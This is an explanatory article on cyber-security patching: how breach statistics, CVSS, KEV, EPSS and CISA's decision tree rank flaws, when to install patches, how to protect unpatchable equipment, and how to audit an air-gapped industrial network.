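In Verizon's 2026 report, 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% the year before, making this the most common way in for the first time. Phishing accounted for 16%, and stolen or guessed passwords fell from 22% to 13%. Verizon's researchers think the rise in exploits has more to do with organisations falling behind on patches than with attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Exploits also came first in Mandiant's investigations, SecurityWeek reported, while email phishing accounted for only 6% of cases, down from 22% in 2022. Phone calls in which the attacker talks an employee into granting access came second.

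More than two thirds of the breaches in Verizon's data therefore started in some other way, and perfect patching would not have kept those intruders out. It might still have slowed them inside the network, where they often need to exploit flaws to move between machines.

The 31% includes both zero-days and flaws that already had a patch. jcmunera notes that attackers had used 29% of the 2025 KEV vulnerabilities before their public disclosure. Since software makers usually disclose a flaw together with its patch, about 70% of these flaws probably had a patch by the time of the first known attack. That 70% is a share of flaws, not of breaches, so it doesn't mean that prompt patching could have prevented 70% of the breaches that began with a flaw. One zero-day in a popular product can lead to hundreds of break-ins, some before the patch and some long after.

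VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploit about 1.4% of all known flaws is consistent with the 31%, which is a share of breaches. Of the roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by mid-November, 1.4% would be about 1,400, and a small number of those cause a large share of all break-ins. A ranked list is therefore worth having, because a team that picked a tenth of its flaws at random would fix only about a tenth of the dangerous ones. The 1.4% is a minimum because it excludes attacks that nobody noticed.

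### What updating achieved before AI

The best historical test of patching strategies concerns advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled groups, many of them state-backed, that pursue chosen targets over long periods. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) used more than 500 public reports to build a database of 86 APTs and 352 of their campaigns between 2008 and 2020.

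Fewer than half of the campaigns (162) exploited a software vulnerability. The others mostly relied on phishing emails written for a particular victim. In 119 of the 162, the attackers used only vulnerabilities that were already in the US government's public database at the time, so even elite attackers rarely needed an undisclosed one.

The researchers then estimated how often an organisation would have been vulnerable to a campaign under different updating habits. They studied five common Windows programs: Microsoft Office, Adobe's Acrobat Reader, Flash Player and Air, and Oracle's Java software. An organisation that installed every release immediately would have made 360 updates over the 12 years, and campaigns aimed at these programs would have succeeded 22–58% of the time. The range is wide because most reports give only the month of an attack. The low figure applies if the update came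 first whenever an update and an attack fell in the same month, and the high figure applies if the attack came first.

Because most companies need time for testing, the study also compared two habits with delays of one, three and seven months:

| Habit | Updates | Success rate, 1 month's delay | 3 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install every release | 337–357 | 58–64% | 72–75% | 86–88% |
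| Install only when a flaw becomes public | 44 | 61–67% | 74–76% | 85–86% |

For a company that needs a month for testing, installing every release was hardly safer than updating only after news of a flaw, which required only 12% as many updates. Paying a specialist firm for early warning of unpublished flaws also made little difference. Delay had a large effect, which Di Tizio and colleagues express in odds, the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. By their low figures, the odds were 4.9 times as high for an organisation that installed every release a month late as for one that updated immediately, and 9.1 times as high for one that was three months late.

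Massacci and Di Tizio later drew a harsher conclusion from the same data: "software updates are not the answer" to the search for more security. They classed the advice to stay up to date as security theatre, and would rather make software companies liable for flaws in their products. They may be right about liability, but the data do not show that updates are useless. Attacks succeeded much more often against an organisation that waited seven months to update than against one that waited one month. The study shows that a company can safely skip most updates if it quickly installs the ones that fix known flaws.

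It is uncertain how far these results apply today. The study covers five programs on office computers, one of them long since withdrawn, and no servers or network devices. It also assumes that every campaign continued until 2020, which overstates the success rates but should distort the comparison between updating habits less. The larger concern is that attackers may now be faster. Even then, 47% of the flaws first exploited after publication were attacked within 30 days. If AI helps attackers exploit more flaws before updates are installed in the same month, their success rate against immediate updating will be closer to the 58% figure than the 22%, and spending a month testing updates will be riskier than it was.

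### Four ways to rank patches

Security teams commonly use four aids to decide what to patch first.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, based on how bad an attack could be and how hard it is to carry out. Most teams use the base score, which doesn't account for the machine's place in the network or whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

The KEV catalogue either lists a flaw as exploited or does not. A listing is solid evidence, but it comes only after somebody has become a victim. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells an earlier and longer list, claims in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that signs of exploitation often appear days, months or even years before CISA lists a flaw.

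The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It is a statistical model fitted to past exploitation, so it can flag a flaw before CISA lists it, but it may be slow to reflect changes in attackers' habits.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree. The user answers a few questions about the flaw and the system, and the answers lead to an action instead of a score. CISA based its 2026 patching deadlines for federal agencies on a version with four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets them out. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? Can strangers reach the system over a public network? Can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it? And does the exploit give total control of the software, or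 only partial control? The 16 possible combinations lead to these deadlines:

| In KEV | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if publicly exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days + forensic check | 3 days + forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days + forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
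| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

To compare the methods, suppose the town water utility has four unpatched flaws. Attackers can automate attacks on all of them except the one in the document viewer, which requires an employee to open a malicious file. All of them give attackers total control except the one on the customer website, which leaks some data. The scores are invented.

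| Finding | CVSS | In KEV | EPSS | CISA deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access device, on the internet | 8.8 | Yes | 90% | 3 days + forensic check |
| Billing database, inside the office network | 9.8 | No | 2% | 60 days |
| Customer website, on the internet | 6.5 | No | 55% | 14 days |
| Document viewer on office computers | 7.8 | Yes | 20% | 14 days |

The utility would patch the database first and the website last if it went by severity. It would patch the remote-access device and the document viewer first, in either order, and then the other two if it went by the KEV catalogue. EPSS ranks them in the order device, website, viewer, database. CISA's tree also puts the device first and the database last, but ranks the website and the viewer equally in between.

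The database ranks first by severity but last by CISA's decision tree, because an outsider cannot reach it. A sixty-day deadline for patching it is reasonable only if that is true in practice, and an intruder who gets in through the remote-access device can easily reach the database. Delaying patches for systems low on the list is therefore only as safe as the network's isolation.

The four questions that set CISA's deadlines also leave out a system's importance to the organisation's mission and to public well-being. Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* notes that the ordinary SSVC tree includes both. A utility should care about the omission, because a pump controller and an office printer with similar flaws would get the same deadline.

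### Can AI make minor flaws dangerous?

All four methods rely partly on what attackers have done or been able to do so far. They will rank some patches too low if AI makes it easier to exploit flaws that were never worth a human expert's time, or to chain minor flaws together. Australia advises applying every patch because of the worry that AI will make chaining easier.

A flaw's initial label can understate what a capable agent can do with it. In one CyberBinGym task, Claude began with a flaw in the encryption program GnuPG that a standard testing tool classed as a read error, which normally lets an attacker see data but not change it. Claude traced the error's effects through the program until it could also write to memory, and broke in. Codex did much the same with a flaw in another program. In four other successful runs, Codex judged the patched flaw too weak to be useful and found a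 better one elsewhere in the old version.

Under the deadline table, if AI turned the website's partial flaw into total control, the deadline would drop from 14 days to three. The effect would be larger for the lowest-priority flaws, which can wait for the next major upgrade. A flaw qualifies only if it is not in the KEV catalogue, strangers cannot reach the system and attackers cannot automate the attack. When CISA tried the method at one large agency, more than 60% of all findings fell into this group, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). If AI agents could reliably carry out those attacks from start to finish, all these findings would be due within 60 days.

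There is less sign of this in real attacks. Finding a flaw is still a long way from having a dependable exploit, as the gap between Codex's 88% and 20% shows. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, add that attackers choose the cheapest route. Stolen passwords, known flaws and deceived employees often cost less than a custom-made exploit, so making flaws cheaper to find does not lead directly to more attacks that use them. Two of the three authors work for Bynario, a security company, but the steady 1.4% fits their argument, since that share should have risen if attackers were using AI to exploit many flaws they once ignored.

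Verizon and Anthropic also studied 793 users whom Anthropic had caught using Claude maliciously between March 2025 and February 2026. These users wanted to do familiar things faster. jcmunera reports that the typical technique they asked for help with already appeared in 55 known pieces of malicious software, and that fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. But the study ended before the surge of discoveries in 2026, and it could not include users whom Anthropic had failed to catch.

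None of this evidence comes from direct tests of attacks that chain several minor flaws. For now, the evidence supports ranking patches by known exploitation and exposure, but not leaving low-ranked patches uninstalled indefinitely. Teams also have to re-rank patches as attackers' abilities change.

### The new deadlines

CISA (2026) issued the deadlines on 10 June as Binding Operational Directive 26-04, giving as one reason that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation. The two directives it replaced gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems, two weeks to fix most flaws in the KEV catalogue, and six months to fix older flaws in the catalogue. Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines by 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive was issued. According to Automox, which sells patching software, CISA will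 review the deadlines every year and may tighten them if attackers' AI improves.

The deadline is counted from when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue or when the agency finds it on one of its machines, whichever comes first. An agency that does not know whether a system is exposed must treat it as exposed. Deadlines change if the circumstances do, so an agency can sometimes gain time by taking a system off the internet. This does not work for the most dangerous flaws. Under the official table, a flaw that is in the KEV catalogue, can be exploited automatically and gives an attacker total control must be fixed within three days, whether or not the system is exposed. Automox's account suggests, incorrectly, that taking the system offline extends the deadline for these flaws too.

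The forensic check exists because a patch does not remove an intruder already inside. Inside Privacy summarises CISA's recommended procedure, which gives an agency two hours from the listing to work out which systems might be affected. During the first day, the agency saves evidence held in memory, which disappears when a computer is switched off, and then installs the patch. It spends the second day looking for signs of unauthorised access and writes its report on the third. Because exploitation so often starts before the patch, the check may matter as much as the patching.

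Agencies will probably struggle to meet three-day deadlines, given the 43-day median in Verizon's data. Tod Beardsley, the former CISA official now at runZero, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can manage it and expects such deadlines to come up often, CyberScoop reported. CISA's own trial put only 1% of findings in the three-day group, but 1% of half a million findings would still be 5,000. Agencies also lack some of the information they need. CISA promises to answer three of the four questions for them, but Garrity found it had done so for only 45.8% of vulnerabilities.

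Utilities and hospitals outside the federal government do not have to comply, but AFCEA reported that CISA has "strongly encouraged" operators of critical infrastructure to adopt the same practices. A plant that can restart its controllers only during a planned shutdown could not meet a three-day deadline.

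## When a patch cannot safely be installed at once

Operators sometimes have good reasons to leave a patch uninstalled. The update may break the system, or an attacker may have tampered with it. The equipment may be impossible to stop, or may lose its certification if its software changes. The makers of some old equipment no longer supply patches.

### Faulty and malicious updates

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The update was a content update, a file that tells CrowdStrike's software how to recognise new kinds of attack, rather than a security patch. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but many of the computers crashed again whenever they started, so technicians had to repair them one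 by one.

The CrowdStrike outage is an argument against sending any change to every machine at once. It is a weaker argument for testing patches longer, because some customers had set CrowdStrike's software to stay a version behind the latest and still received the faulty file. The setting applied only to the program itself, not to files like this one.

Malicious updates are rarer and harder to guard against. In 2020 intruders hid a back door in updates for Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. Around 18,000 customers received the infected updates, and the intruders then broke into a much smaller number of them, including several US government departments. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature because the intruders had added the back door before the company signed them. A signature proves only that nobody has altered a file since it was signed.

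Waiting would not have helped much either. The infected updates went out from March and nobody exposed the back door until December, so a customer who held back every update for a month would still have installed it. Restricting the program's connections offers better protection, because a back door is hard for an intruder to use on a server that cannot contact outside addresses.

### Equipment that cannot stop or has no patch

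In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers made by Abbott, because a nearby attacker could have reprogrammed them by radio. Patients had to visit a clinic, where the pacemaker ran in a backup mode for about three minutes during the update. In earlier updates, 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely, a rate that would mean about 14 failures among the 465,000. The risk was small, but nobody had reported an attack on a patient, so it was not obvious that every patient should update immediately.

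In an industrial plant, even updating an office computer can interrupt operations. In March 2008, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear power station in Georgia updated a computer on the business network that exchanged data with a control system. When the computer restarted, it reset the control system's data. The safety systems treated the missing readings as a loss of cooling water and shut down the reactor, which was out of service for two days.

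Certification is another obstacle. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, explains that makers and regulators often certify medical equipment and industrial systems only with a defined set of software. A hospital that installs an unapproved patch on a scanner may therefore lose the right to use the scanner.

Other systems are so old that no patch is coming. When the WannaCry worm spread through Britain's National Health Service in 2017, a significant minority of the service's systems still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting three years earlier. Lee counts this among the causes of the damage. US agencies faced a similar problem in 2025, during an attack campaign against Cisco firewalls. CISA's *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices* ordered them to account for every such device, look for signs of intrusion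 and upgrade those they were keeping. They had to disconnect any that Cisco no longer supported.

The premise that operators can fix their known weaknesses now with existing means is reasonable for most office computers and web servers, but not for a controller that runs all year or a scanner whose maker has gone out of business.

### Patch early or wait?

An organisation that can install a patch still has to decide when. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, treated this as a choice between two risks that change over time. The risk from a faulty patch falls as other people install it and report problems. The risk of a break-in rises as more attackers learn to use the flaw. Their rule is to install the patch on the first day *t* when

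*p*<sub>fail</sub>(*t*) × *R* + *A* ≤ *p*<sub>breach</sub>(*t*) × *B*.

Here *p*<sub>fail</sub> is the chance that the patch has a fault nobody has reported yet, and *p*<sub>breach</sub> is the chance of a break-in if the organisation has not patched by then. *R* is the cost of recovering from a bad patch, *A* is the cost of installing the patch, and *B* is the cost of a break-in.

Beattie and colleagues examined 136 vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001 to estimate how often patches are faulty. Vendors had released patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Half of the problems were found within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. Fewer faults were found after 10 days, and the rate dropped noticeably again after 30, so they suggested patching at one of those two points.

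That advice rests on only half of the model, because the researchers had no usable figures for the chance of a break-in. The 10 and 30 days therefore reflect how fast people found faults in patches, regardless of what attackers were doing. The 18% may also overstate the danger, because a maker can revise a patch for a minor reason. Shostack, who co-wrote the paper, adds in *Microsoft and Security* that administrators remember bad patches but forget good ones. The paper concedes in a footnote that waiting would work much less well if everyone did it, since somebody has to install a patch before its faults can show.

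An example with invented numbers shows how faster exploitation changes the best day to install a patch. Suppose a new patch has a 10% chance of being faulty, a faulty one costs $100,000 to recover from, and the chance of an undiscovered fault halves every four days. A break-in costs $1 million. Once attackers have an exploit, each unpatched day brings a 1 in 5,000 chance of a break-in, an expected cost of $200 a day. The table adds the two expected costs and leaves out installation, which costs the same on any day.

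| Day of installation | Exploit on day 20 | Exploit on day 1 | Exploit on day 1, four times as many attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | $5,000 | $5,600 | **$7,400** |
| 8 | $2,500 | $3,900 | $8,100 |
| 12 | $1,250 | **$3,450** | $10,050 |
| 16 | $625 | $3,625 | $12,625 |
| 20 | **$313** | $4,113 | $15,513 |
| 24 | $956 | $4,756 | $18,556 |

When the exploit takes 20 days to appear, waiting until then costs nothing and lets other people find faults in the patch. If the exploit appears on day 1, the best day to install the patch moves forward to day 12, and four times as many attacks move it to day 4. Even with perfect timing, the cost rises from about $300 to $7,400.

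The researchers recommend patching on the day the two costs cross, but this is only roughly the day with the lowest total cost. With an exploit on day 1 and the original number of attacks, the costs cross on day 10, while the total is lowest on day 12.

The best day to install a patch also depends on how much a faulty one would cost. If a faulty update stopped a treatment plant and cost $1 million instead of $100,000, the best day under the heaviest attack would be day 18, at an expected cost of about $18,000. It can therefore be right to patch a web server at once but wait to patch a pump controller with the same flaw.

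### What the Australian Signals Directorate asks of boards

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), published on 6 July for government, critical infrastructure and large enterprises, favours patching internet-facing services quickly. The agency asks boards to increase their "risk appetite" for brief outages of these services, more frequent patch windows and the occasional bad patch. It also asks them to be less willing to run internet-facing services that suppliers no longer support.

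Staff should then rapidly patch or otherwise protect these services against flaws of every severity. They should automate the work if the risk of a bad patch is acceptably low or they can easily undo the change. The agency also recommends listing all internet-facing services daily and removing the unnecessary ones.

The Australian guidance is stricter than the US rules for federal agencies. CISA's directive requires agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities rapidly but lets them defer action on lower-risk ones. The Australian guidance recommends acting quickly on both in internet-facing services, because attackers can chain minor flaws together.

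Involving the board makes sense because the people who install patches may consider only the risk they will be blamed for. They are easily blamed when an update causes an outage, but a break-in through an old flaw may never be traced to their decision to delay a patch. Advance approval from the board also makes it easier for them to act quickly.

For devices that do not face the internet, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests only that organisations consider, as a medium-term step, which ones would benefit from timely patching. So a water company could follow the guidance in full and still update its controllers only once a year.

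British advice also allows exceptions. In May 2026 the NCSC recommended updating by default except on safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Its earlier guidance, as summarised by The Stack, was to update internet-facing software within five days, other software within a week, and internal or air-gapped systems within two weeks. The NCSC accepted that leaving a system unpatched could be rational if the flaw was hard to reach and the system was about to be retired. It considered a shortage of staff or a fear of incompatibility a weaker reason for not patching, and wanted senior leaders to make that decision themselves.

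### Making a bad update less costly

Organisations can patch sooner if a faulty update does less harm. With a *staged rollout*, they install an update on a few machines first and on the rest only if those keep working. A utility with 300 office computers might update ten in the morning, 90 in the afternoon and the others the next day. If the update crashes computers, the utility has ten to repair instead of 300, but the last group stays exposed for another day.

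*Rollback* means returning a system to its previous version. It requires a copy of the old software and settings, and a machine that still works well enough to accept them. CrowdStrike's customers often did not have a working machine, because their computers crashed before anyone could reach them remotely. Rollback also brings back the flaw the patch fixed, so the system needs some other protection until the maker releases a better patch.

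If these precautions halved the cost of a bad patch in the example above, from $100,000 to $50,000, the best day to install a patch under the heaviest attack would move from day 4 to day 1. Preparing for rollback can therefore speed up patching more than telling staff to hurry.

*Hot patching* replaces faulty code while the program is running, so no restart is needed. The NCSC recommends it, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Hot patching avoids the interruption, but the new code may still be faulty. It also works only where the manufacturer has built in support for it, which is uncommon in older industrial equipment.

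Many updates combine security fixes with new features, and every extra change can cause a fault. The Australian Signals Directorate advises buying from suppliers that release security patches separately, so that customers can install them automatically at low risk.

### Protecting equipment without a patch

Operators use compensating controls to protect equipment that has to stay unpatched. The simplest is to take the equipment off the internet. An engineer can still reach a controller from home through a well-maintained gateway, which keeps the controller hidden from outside scans. Segmentation can then limit which computers inside the organisation can connect to it. Lee points out that this suits operational technology, because a controller usually communicates with the same few machines every day and an operator can block all the others without disrupting normal work.

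Traffic filtering, sometimes called virtual patching, goes further by examining the content of messages. For example, if a controller crashes when it receives a command longer than 256 characters, a firewall in front of it can read each incoming command and discard any that exceed that length. The controller still has the flaw, but an attacker whose commands must pass through the firewall can't exploit it.

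A filter has to match the flaw closely, because attackers can rewrite the exploit to get past one that is too narrow, and one that is too broad may block a legitimate command to a pump. Encryption can prevent the filter from reading the traffic, and the filter can't stop an intruder who is already on the controller's side of the firewall. Lee works for Cisco, which sells such firewalls. He recommends them but considers an approved patch the best option.

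Filtering is most valuable when the wait is long. If the plant in the earlier example is under the heaviest attack and its next shutdown is 90 days after the patch's release, the expected cost of a break-in before then is about $71,000. A filter that stopped nine attacks in ten would reduce that to about $7,100.

### Can AI write the filters?

Writing a good filter by hand takes days, so filters are more useful if the work can be automated. In *REFN*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write them. Their system collects a description of the flaw, the rules of the relevant network protocol and recordings of normal and malicious traffic. The model drafts a filter, and the system tests it on the recordings. The training rewards filters that block attacks and penalises those that miss attacks or block normal traffic, so the model improves without human grading. The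 finished filter runs on a gateway in front of the vulnerable devices.

The researchers tested it on 22 families of known exploits and on normal traffic from 65 device types. For comparison, ten people with experience in vulnerability-hunting competitions tried to patch the devices from official documentation and to write filters by hand.

| Method | Attacks missed | False alarms | Average time to protection |
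|---|---|---|---|
| Manual patching | 81.9% | 6.8% | 5 days 9.6 hours |
| Manual filtering | 89.3% | 3.2% | 3 days 6.6 hours |
| REFN | 7.1% | 0.3% | 3.65 hours |

REFN's filters also took only about a second to install, while patching interrupted a device for several minutes.

Many of the devices in the comparison were hard or impossible to patch, for example because the update was incompatible or somebody had to plug in a cable to install it, so the 81.9% does not mean that patches usually fail to stop attacks. The comparison is therefore most relevant to the old and embedded equipment for which operators need filters anyway. Yu and colleagues present REFN as a stopgap until patches arrive, not a replacement for them.

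A bigger weakness is that the researchers trained and tested the model on the same 22 families, which include well-known attacks such as WannaCry and Log4j. The result shows that the system can produce working filters for attacks it has examples of. It is little evidence that the system can do so for a new flaw with no recorded attacks, which is the situation on the day a patch comes out. Encrypted traffic accounted for 19% of the failed filters. The researchers left tests against AI-made attacks for later.

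The paper's own results also contradict its headline claim that REFN is at least 21.1% more accurate than the alternatives. Filters written by general-purpose language models missed every attack but still scored 92.5% for accuracy, because most of the traffic was harmless. REFN scored 99.2%, only about 7% higher. The share of attacks missed is a more useful measure, and REFN did far better on it than any alternative tested.

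### Replacing unsupported equipment

Filters and restricted connections give defenders more time, but the known flaws in an unsupported device keep accumulating. The US government has therefore made replacement compulsory for one important group, unsupported *edge devices*. Edge devices sit on the boundary of a network, where outsiders can reach them, and include firewalls, routers and the gateways that staff use to work remotely. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), which CISA published jointly with the FBI and the NCSC in February, warns that state-backed attackers use unsupported edge devices to enter otherwise modern networks.

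The rules are in Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which applies to civilian federal agencies. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* sets out the timetable:

- **At once:** install a supported version of the software if there is one, unless the update would hinder a mission-critical function.
- **By May 2026:** report every device that appears on CISA's list of high-risk unsupported models.
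- **By February 2027:** remove the listed devices that have lost support by then, and extend the inventory to all unsupported edge devices and those due to lose support within a year.
- **By August 2027:** remove all the unsupported edge devices identified.
- **By February 2028:** have a continuous process for finding devices that are about to lose support and removing them before they do.

Until an organisation can replace a device, CISA advises running the maker's last software release. That closes the flaws known when support ended, but not those found since. CISA also urges organisations outside the federal government to follow the directive, though it cannot compel them. A small utility would have to pay for new equipment itself.

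The directive does not apply to operational technology. For example, a federal agency that runs a dam must replace an unsupported firewall at the edge of its office network but may keep an unsupported controller on the dam's gates. Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that a coalition urged CISA in October 2026 to issue a separate directive for federal operational technology. Government auditors had found that agencies were not carrying out the steps already required of them.

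## What an air gap is and how to check one

An unpatched controller is safe only while attackers cannot reach it. Many operators have not checked for years whether attackers can, and investigators who check often find connections the operator did not know about.

### What counts as an air gap

Two systems separated by an air gap have no network connection between them, wired or wireless, but people can still carry data across. The *Internet Security Glossary*, which Robert Shirey compiled for internet engineers in 2007, defines an air gap partly by the condition that data pass between the systems only by hand.

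Operators sometimes use the term "air gap" for weaker arrangements. A firewall joins two networks and applies rules about which traffic may pass. A virtual local area network (VLAN), a common form of segmentation, makes one physical switch treat its sockets as if they belonged to separate networks. A one-way link, or *data diode*, typically has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so no data can travel back.

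| Arrangement | Can readings leave automatically? | Can an outsider send commands in? | What stops the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No | Not over a network | There is no path |
| One-way link pointing outwards | Yes | Not through the link | The hardware has no return path |
| Firewall | Yes, if the rules allow it | Yes, if the rules allow it or the attacker can change them | Rules and software |
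| VLAN on a shared switch | Yes, if the settings allow it | Yes, if the attacker can change the settings | Settings on the switch |

The main difference is what an attacker can change remotely. An intruder with administrator rights on a firewall can rewrite its rules, but adding a transmitter to a fibre requires physical access. ASD's ACSC (2026), the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, calls VLANs and similar settings "minimally effective" at separating a control network from others, and accepts them only as a temporary measure.

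A one-way link protects a plant only if it carries data outwards. It can then send tank levels to the offices while blocking every command from them, whereas an inward link can deliver a malicious file. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* warns against installing two one-way devices (data diodes) in opposite directions and managing the traffic with ordinary software, because that restores a two-way connection.

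The Australian guide also distinguishes two ideas that the term "air gap" conflates. *Physical separation* means the control network shares no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers, with any other network. *Isolation* means staff can disconnect the control network and keep the plant running. A plant with its own switches and servers can therefore be physically separate even if a cable normally links it to the offices. It can be isolated only if it keeps running when somebody unplugs that cable.

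### Four hard cases

**A maintenance laptop** is part of the plant's network while it is plugged in. If its Wi-Fi or mobile connection is also on, the laptop can connect the plant to the internet, and there is no air gap. If both are off, the air gap holds, but malicious software that the laptop picked up earlier at another site can still spread to the plant's computers.

A vendor's cellular modem that stays plugged in breaks the air gap even if the vendor uses it only twice a year, because an attacker can try to connect through it at any time. If staff unplug it between sessions, the plant is air-gapped for most of the year but needs the protections of a connected plant during the sessions.

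**A shared login server** also breaks the gap. Even if a firewall blocks all direct traffic between the offices and the plant, an intruder who takes over a server that checks passwords for both can create an account that works on the plant's computers. ASD's ACSC lists other shared services that cause similar problems, including backups, storage, time synchronisation and physical servers that run virtual machines for both networks.

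A plant with a perfect air gap can still be infected through a USB stick, which carries files across the gap without creating a network connection.

### How malicious software crosses a real gap

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control computers had no internet connection. It spread on USB sticks by exploiting a zero-day in the way Windows displayed shortcut icons, so a user could infect a computer just by opening the stick's folder. Stuxnet then looked for the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers, changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the changes from the operators. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

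In a more recent case, the security company ESET reported in October 2024 that a spying group it calls GoldenJackal had stolen files from air-gapped government computers in Europe. When somebody plugged a USB stick into an internet-connected computer that had the group's software on it, the software hid a program on the stick. Once the program ran on the isolated computer, it collected information and hid that on the stick too. When staff carried the stick back to the connected computer, the software there sent the information to the attackers.

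In laboratory experiments, researchers have also used radio emissions, heat and fan noise to move data off isolated computers, but these methods are slow and usually require malicious software to be on the computer already.

Air gaps are still useful, even though Stuxnet and GoldenJackal crossed them. An attacker with a live connection can try a command, read the error message and try another within seconds, which AI agents do well. An attacker who depends on a USB stick may wait days for one reply, or must build the whole plan into the software beforehand. That takes detailed knowledge of the plant and somebody to carry the stick.

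Operators can reduce the risk by allowing only approved USB sticks and checking each one on a separate scanning computer. This would probably not have stopped Stuxnet in its first months, when no scanner could recognise it.

### How isolation is lost

Operators usually lose isolation through a series of small changes, each made for a good reason, rather than by deciding to give it up. A vendor offers cheaper support if its engineers can connect from home, or the IT department moves everyone to a single login system. A contractor may install a temporary link for testing and leave it in place. Five years later, nobody knows what the cable is for, and staff leave it connected because unplugging it might stop the plant.

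New equipment can also add connections, since some industrial controllers come with a built-in cellular modem. The NCSC advises buyers to ask suppliers for a list of every component in a product, because hidden devices can change how a network connects to the outside. It also notes that an unsecured radio link inside a plant can form part of the network's edge even if it is missing from the network diagram.

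Even a small risk per change adds up. Suppose a plant makes ten changes a year, and each has a 3% chance of leaving behind an unrecorded connection. After five years, the chance that the plant is still isolated is 22%. If staff find and remove every such connection once a year, the chance never falls below 74%.

### An audit in eight steps

An isolation audit compares what the operator believes about the network with what is physically there. It needs several steps because each one misses some kinds of connection.

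1. **List the assets.** Staff walk through the plant and write down every controller, workstation, switch, radio, camera and backup power unit, along with who maintains it. They can miss devices in closed cabinets and modems inside other equipment, so they should compare the list with purchase records. An automatic scan is faster but can crash old controllers. A 2005 paper from Sandia National Laboratories describes a simple sweep, which only asked each address whether a device was there, that froze a chip factory's control system and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers.

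2. **Draw the intended connections.** For each one, the drawing should give the owner, the information it carries and the reason it exists. ASD's ACSC advises including vendor access, cloud services, mobile and satellite links, and connections to other utilities. This step disturbs nothing, but it records only what people know or remember.

3. **Compare the drawing with the equipment.** Staff export the firewall's rules and the routing tables, which tell network devices where to send traffic, and trace the cables by hand. Firewall rules cannot reveal a link that bypasses the firewall, such as a computer with one network card in the offices and another in the plant. Reading settings is normally safe, but pulling out a cable to see where it leads is not.

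4. **Watch real traffic passively.** Most modern switches can copy the traffic that passes through them to a recording computer, which sends nothing itself. Staff then look for addresses that do not belong to the plant. The recording misses links that happen to be silent and traffic that never passes through that switch, so it should run long enough to catch weekly and monthly jobs. Copying traffic can overload an old switch, and inserting a separate recording device briefly interrupts the connection.

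5. **Look for modems and wireless links.** Staff open cabinets, look for antennas and SIM cards, check mobile phone bills and ask every vendor what it has installed. A radio survey can find transmitters that are switched on. It will miss a modem that is off that day, and the bills will miss one that the vendor pays for. Opening a cabinet is low-risk if staff touch nothing inside.

6. **Scan from outside.** Internet scanning services already list many exposed devices, so staff can look up their own addresses without touching the equipment. The NCSC recommends covering every public address the organisation holds, including those it believes are unused. The search can miss modems, because their addresses belong to the mobile carrier, and it cannot see private cellular networks at all. Sending new probes to a live controller carries the same danger as an internal scan.

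7. **Disconnect the plant and see whether it runs.** This reveals dependencies that nobody had noticed, and it is the riskiest step because its purpose is to find out what breaks. Staff should do it at a quiet time, ready to operate by hand. ASD's ACSC recommends testing all vital systems together, since a test of one may hide its dependence on another. A short test misses problems that take days to appear, such as an expired software licence. It also cannot prove that the plant is isolated, because a plant with an unknown modem will run perfectly well after staff unplug all the links they know about.

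8. **Repeat after every change, and at fixed intervals as well.** Fixed intervals matter because people forget to report some changes. Between audits, monitoring tools can test regularly whether the control network and the office network can reach each other, and raise an alarm if they can.

### The audit in a water plant

Suppose the town water utility from the earlier example does this audit. Its drawing shows a control-room workstation, three controllers and a storage tank on a hill, with no link to the offices or the internet.

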